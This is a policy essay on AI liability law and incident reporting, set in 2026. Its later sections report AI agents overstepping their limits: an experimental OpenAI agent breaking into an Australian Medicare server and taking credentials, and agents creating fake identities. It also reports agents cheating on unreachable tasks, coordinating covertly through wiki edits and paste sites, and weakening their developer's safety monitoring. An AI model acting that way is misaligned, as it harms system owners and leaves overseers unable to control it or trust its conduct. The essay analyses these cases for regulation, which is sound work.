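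The difference between the two standards is smaller in practice than in theory. To prove that a product's design was defective, plaintiffs in many states must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which resembles an argument about carelessness. Proving carelessness can also be difficult with a new technology. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One reason was that Walters had not shown what precautions a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have taken.

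### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and applies however the software reaches the user, so a program on a disk, an app on a phone and a hosted chatbot all count. Member states must apply the directive to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones.

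An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence.

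Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have been a good test of this rule. According to the preamble, manufacturers should not be liable when owners fail to install a safety update they were offered. This should help a company that publishes a corrected version of its open weights.

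The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore exempts a student who uploads a model for free, but not a company that charges for one. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption applies to a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid service. If a business builds a student's free model into its own product, the business alone is liable for the model's defects.

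Someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can become liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and changes the product in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. This test reflects the actual danger better than the AI Act guidelines' measure of training computation. But a careful developer will have foreseen that someone might remove a model's refusals, so the person who removes them might, oddly, not count as the manufacturer.

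The directive does not remove the problem of harmful words, because its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A claimant misled by a chatbot would presumably argue, as Garcia did, that the AI system was defective, while the company would argue that the complaint was about information. The EU also has no separate liability law for AI, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025.

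### Bills in Congress

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability, and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a case, but the plaintiff would still have to collect from a company whose money may all be abroad.

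Under such a law, companies could no longer get a claim dismissed by arguing that a chatbot is a service. Courts would still have to decide what makes a model defective when it gives one wrong answer among thousands of right ones.

### Carriers and information services

A telephone company is not usually liable for what callers say. It is a common carrier, which means it must serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination, and it has little control over what they say. AI companies might want similar protection, and some of their customers might want a right to be served, especially those who lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

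American telecommunications law has long distinguished carrying a message from processing it. In its *Computer II* decision of 1980, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined a basic service as one that carries the customer's information essentially unchanged. A service was "enhanced" if a computer acted on the message's content, gave the customer different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. The FCC regulated basic services as common carriage and left enhanced services largely unregulated, so that the computer industry could develop without telephone regulation.

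Congress kept a similar distinction in 1996, between telecommunications services and information services. For years the FCC switched between the two classifications for internet access. It chose telecommunications again in 2024, but in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband companies offer an information service, because they give customers the ability to retrieve and use information. The FCC therefore could not regulate them as common carriers.

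If internet access counts as an information service, a chatbot almost certainly does too. The statute's definition lists "generating" information first, and users want a chatbot to answer their questions rather than send back the same words. But the label is of little use in an injury case, because it mainly keeps the FCC's carrier rules from applying and does not determine who should pay for a harmful answer.

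Common carriage would also conflict with safety. Anthropic caught the 2025 hackers because it watched for suspicious activity, and it closed their accounts. It also vets the customers who want its most dangerous tools. A carrier that must serve everyone and not interfere with their messages could do little of this. A right to be served might still make sense if it barred only arbitrary refusals and let providers keep their safety checks.

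### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. Congress was partly responding to a New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its forums. Section 230 let companies remove material without becoming liable for everything they left up.

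Section 230's protection can be broad. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that it barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while the store carried many cryptocurrency scams, and dismissed the suit for the time being (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The states similarly accuse OpenAI of making false promises about safety. But unlike the scam apps, which other people made, ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model.

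Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it helped to create or develop, even in part. An AI company can argue that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it composes advice that nobody wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might not be protected. The defendants in *Garcia* didn't make Section 230 one of their main arguments.

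Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude claims about generative AI from Section 230. It would remove some doubt, but AI companies would still face the problem Prodigy had. OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned weakens the more closely it reads its users' conversations. Courts or legislators could protect companies that monitor and respond reasonably, without giving them immunity for whatever their models write.

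### A wrong answer about a blood thinner

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. It wrongly says yes, and she suffers a serious bleed. She might have used the model maker's own app, or a pharmacy's app that sends her question to the same model through an API. Or a hobbyist might have downloaded the model, fine-tuned it on medical conversations and posted it online for free, and she ran that version at home. The table shows how each label would affect her claim.

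| Label | Maker's own app | Pharmacy's app | Fine-tuned download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Maker liable if a defect caused the answer | Pharmacy liable, and the maker too if its model was defective | Probably no strict liability for the hobbyist |
| Service | Maker liable if careless | Either company liable if careless | Hobbyist perhaps liable if careless, but may be hard to find |
| Carrier | Poor fit, because the model wrote the answer | Poor fit | No company carried her question |
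| Section 230 | Weak defence | Pharmacy can say another company created the answer | Strong defence for the site that hosted the file |

In the first setting, the maker would probably say that she is complaining about information, as the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia did. She would do better to point to a design choice, such as letting the model answer questions about medicines without checking a drug database. If she has to prove carelessness, the maker might show that its model answers 9,999 in 10,000 such questions correctly, perhaps more than a busy pharmacist does. That would be a good defence for a service but a poor one for a manufacturer, since a soft drinks company is liable for a bottle that explodes however good its factory is. Courts have not settled whether to treat a rare wrong answer like a faulty bottle or like a pharmacist's honest mistake.

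Responsibility for the pharmacy's app is divided between two companies. The pharmacy chose the model, wrote its instructions and put its name on the app, while the maker trained the model and may never have known what the pharmacy used it for. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* points out that Conway treated Google as a component maker, which would matter here. Under the Florida rule she applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product that became defective as a result. Selling API access on standard terms to thousands of firms looks much less like substantial participation than what Garcia alleged Google did. If the model was sound and the pharmacy's instructions caused the error, the pharmacy should pay. In the EU, if the model was defective, the woman could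 sue both companies for the full amount and leave them to divide the cost.

Section 230 is more useful to the pharmacy than to the maker, because the pharmacy could argue that it only displayed an answer created by another company's model. That argument fails if the pharmacy's instructions helped shape the answer, as they usually would.

If the woman had used the download, she would be far less likely to be compensated for the same injury. Strict liability generally applies to people in the business of selling, so it would not cover a hobbyist who gave the model away, and the EU directive would probably exempt them too. The original developer can argue that someone else changed the model after its release. Conway's reasoning about duty would also help the developer, because it requires that the defendant be able to control the risk. The woman could argue that the developer gave up that control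 by choosing to publish the weights, and that unsafe alterations were foreseeable. That argument is stronger if the developer never tested what an altered copy would do.

### What liability adds to safety

Liability does not require legislators to predict every harm. Garcia could sue over a chatbot that claimed to be human without needing a specific rule about such claims. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, which outsiders rarely see otherwise. Garcia's case against Google relied partly on internal warnings about an earlier chatbot model.

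The threat of damages gives companies a reason to fix problems early. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, and OpenAI released its version for teenagers after dozens of private suits. The suits may not have caused these changes, since regulators, parents and journalists were also pressing the companies.

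This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of

0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion,

so it is well worth buying. But a company with $200 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard saves the company itself only

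0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million.

A company that considered only its legal bills would not buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could help up to the policy limit, but no insurer could cover the largest disasters, and damages cannot restore lives. For harms on that scale, a government has to require the safeguard in advance, as the EU does by making developers of the most capable models test for systemic risks.

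Liability also depends on tracing the harm to a model. Garcia could read her son's conversations, and the woman with the blood thinner would have her chat history. A company that has been hacked usually can't tell which model the intruder used, let alone whether it was a distilled copy that had learned the skill from another company's model. The EU's presumptions help claimants who can't explain how a product failed, but only if they know which product to blame.

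Even a claimant who knows who made the model may be unable to collect damages. When a foreign company sells a product in Europe, the directive lets an injured person sue the importer or the company's representative there. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 from a public site may have no importer to sue. Companies that run their own chatbots, keep records and have assets within a court's reach are the easiest to hold liable, but they are also the ones that can monitor and correct their models.

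## AI agents that caused harm no user intended

All the injury suits involve someone who chose to use a chatbot. But in June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running for its own training and testing, not for a customer, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had given the agent a harmless question to answer.

### The Medicare breach

The agent was asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI trains its models on research tasks like this to make them better at finding public information. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

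*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent ran on an experimental internal model that it never intended to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents had also visited the sites of three other Australian public bodies, and in one case they used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system.

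Documents tabled in parliament show that news of the breach was slow to reach the Australian government. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. The Hugging Face intrusion in July prompted OpenAI to review billions of agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office first heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

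OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened for nearly eight of the 12 weeks between the breach and the email. It knew for the other four but told nobody in Australia. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, which turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's public apology 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), came with an account that listed credentials among the things the model took.

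### Tests, training runs and one fitness class

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. The best known is the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved agents that no customer was using. It happened during internal capability experiments, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*.

Outsiders found some of the activity before OpenAI described it. Independent researchers told Fortune (2026) that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some to coordinate work on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. OpenAI confirmed another incident, involving a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) wrote that unnamed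 employees had known about it for weeks and said executives pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone. It called the incident misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing them.

In four days of tests in late July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI directed at real people and organisations. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Cai in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Both companies had already released the models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to at least some customers, but the institute, a government body, was running them as a test. Meta acknowledged a similar case on 5 August, according to an article by Sibenco. One of its models exploited a security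 flaw in an external service after an outside evaluator accidentally gave it internet access, so this was also a test rather than a public service.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and his request led to a hack. He was an ordinary user of a working assistant and had not asked it to break into anything.

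Anthropic and OpenAI later published reports on their incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says the companies mostly blamed small operational mistakes that left agents connected to the internet, and tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated. If that is right, a model with no hostile goal can do this kind of damage when it has internet access and a goal it cannot reach by permitted means.

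### Why rules on weights, access and outputs miss these cases

Nobody exported, published or stole the weights of OpenAI's experimental model in June, so an export licence or a security standard for weights would have made no difference.

Rules on access work only when there is a customer, and in the Medicare case there was no customer because OpenAI had set the task itself. China's 2023 rules for AI services expressly exclude models that a company uses only internally. A review before release, like the voluntary American one, does not help with a model the company never plans to release.

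OpenAI wanted the agent to produce a spending figure, which no law forbids. The commands the agent sent while looking for that figure caused the damage. A law can cover an agent's actions as well as its words, but computer intrusion offences usually require a person who meant to get in. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, ABC News, 2026). The government has accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law.

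### Regulating the company

In every case except the fitness class, the only thing a government could have regulated was an organisation that trained or tested powerful models. In 2025 Dean Ball, the former White House adviser now at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating such organisations directly. Under their approach, a law would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as very high annual spending on AI research. The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including training, security and internal use. Bank supervisors similarly look at how a bank manages its risks rather than approving each loan.

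This has two advantages over a rule about individual models. It applies before a model has a name, a price or any users. Regulators also don't have to decide whether an experimental version, a fine-tuned copy and the product on sale are one model or three.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use training compute to decide which models they cover, but they place most duties on the company, and the heavier duties depend on its revenue.

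| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models, also defined by compute |
| Who has the heavier duties | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
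| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July as the first such requirement in any state.

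California gives internal use more attention than most AI laws do. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Both California and New York require incident reports to state whether internal use was involved, as IRMI explains for the New York law.

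### Would the Medicare breach have been reported?

SB 53 was already in force in June. OpenAI easily exceeds the law's revenue threshold, and the experimental model was presumably large enough to count, though that depends on its training compute. The difficulty is the four-part definition of a "critical safety incident".

1. Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury. Nobody touched the weights.
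2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach exposed some files and statistics.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent broke into Services Australia's server, and OpenAI's account does not describe it deceiving OpenAI.

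OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the breach to California. On 20 October, the company disclosed that agents had weakened its own safety monitoring, and that incident comes closer to the fourth part.

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. If OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit, had that law been in force, would have made the report due on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks that passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

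The report would also have gone to emergency officials in California. They or the state's attorney general may pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list includes no foreign government, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The US government could have told the Australian government, but only if California officials had first chosen to share the report with it. New York's regulator has more freedom. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says it may send reports to "other governmental entities". These might include an Australian agency, but the regulator decides whether to share a report.

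New York's law might not have applied. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and OpenAI could argue that this excludes an experimental model it trained and ran elsewhere. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 fit the facts better. According to Mondaq's summary, it counted a model acting "other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York replaced that text in 2026 with one closer to California's.

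SB 53 might still have mattered in two indirect ways. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so if OpenAI had promised to keep experimental agents off other people's systems, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for OpenAI. SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect them if they tell a reporter, which is how the public learned about the German wiki.

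### Australia's answer

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an Australian regulator to enforce new legal standards on every frontier AI company wanting to operate in the country. The planned duties include managing serious risks, letting outside experts test systems, publishing safety plans and alerting the government quickly when something goes wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). According to the Associated Press, companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, and have security controls covering all stages of development.

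That wording would fit the Medicare breach much better than SB 53 does, because it does not require an injury or a public product. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet said how large the fines would be. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

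But a national law protects only one country. If an agent breaks into a hospital in a country with no such law, the hospital depends on the developer's goodwill. A simpler rule would require a developer to tell the owner of any system its agent has entered without permission, whatever country the owner is in, as soon as the developer finds out. Services Australia could then have fixed the vulnerability in August. The first notice might contain errors, as OpenAI's did, but the developer could correct them later.

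A broad reporting duty could also send a regulator more reports than it could handle. The British testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in four days, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Requiring a report only when an agent gets into or damages somebody else's system would exclude most of the odd behavior but still cover the Medicare breach.

### Small developers and open weights

Company-based laws leave out many people who can run a capable agent. SB 53 covers only developers that themselves use, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so someone who downloads a model and retrains it slightly has no duties under the law. A developer above that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A large company that publishes its weights is covered, but it cannot see what other people's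 agents do with the model, so it has nothing to report.

California's legislators recognized part of this gap, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Leaving out smaller developers is defensible for now, because the known incidents come mainly from the few companies that train the strongest models and run very large numbers of agents. It will be harder to defend as open models catch up, which takes about six months for hacking ability. A law that regulates companies therefore cannot replace testing open-weight models before release.

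### Thresholds that age

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose a certain level of hacking skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations to reach this year and a third as many next year. A developer could then reach it next year with about 7 × 10^25 operations and stay outside SB 53.

A revenue threshold has a different flaw. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product has almost no revenue, so it would be exempt from the framework and the internal-use summaries even if all use of its best model were internal. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York instead adopted California's revenue threshold in 2026, replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer.

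The usual reply is that governments can update the numbers. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. New York gave a new office the power to make rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that an active state legislature can keep up. It argues that Congress could not, and that a federal law would have to let an agency decide which developers and incidents to cover.

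### Reports that come too late

An incident report comes too late to protect the first victim. The same paper criticizes SB 53 for not requiring a company to reduce a danger it has found, setting no minimum standard for safety frameworks and assigning nobody to check them. A company could lawfully publish a framework in which it promises almost nothing. Illinois's audits will add the checking, but if a company has promised little, an auditor who compares its conduct with its framework will find that it complied.

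Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes California's approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. The incidents of 2026 give this approach some support. The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. Sibenco points out that Meta's incident, Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's all arose in test environments run by the same outside firm, Irregular. A regulator that received prompt reports from all three companies could have noticed this and warned Irregular's other clients.

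Reports work best when companies also take precautions before starting an agent. In October the Australian inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. Such an expert might have struggled to find one break-in among billions of runs, but could have asked beforehand why an experimental model without its full safeguards had a live internet connection. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, and Kwon told the inquiry that new monitoring lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't.
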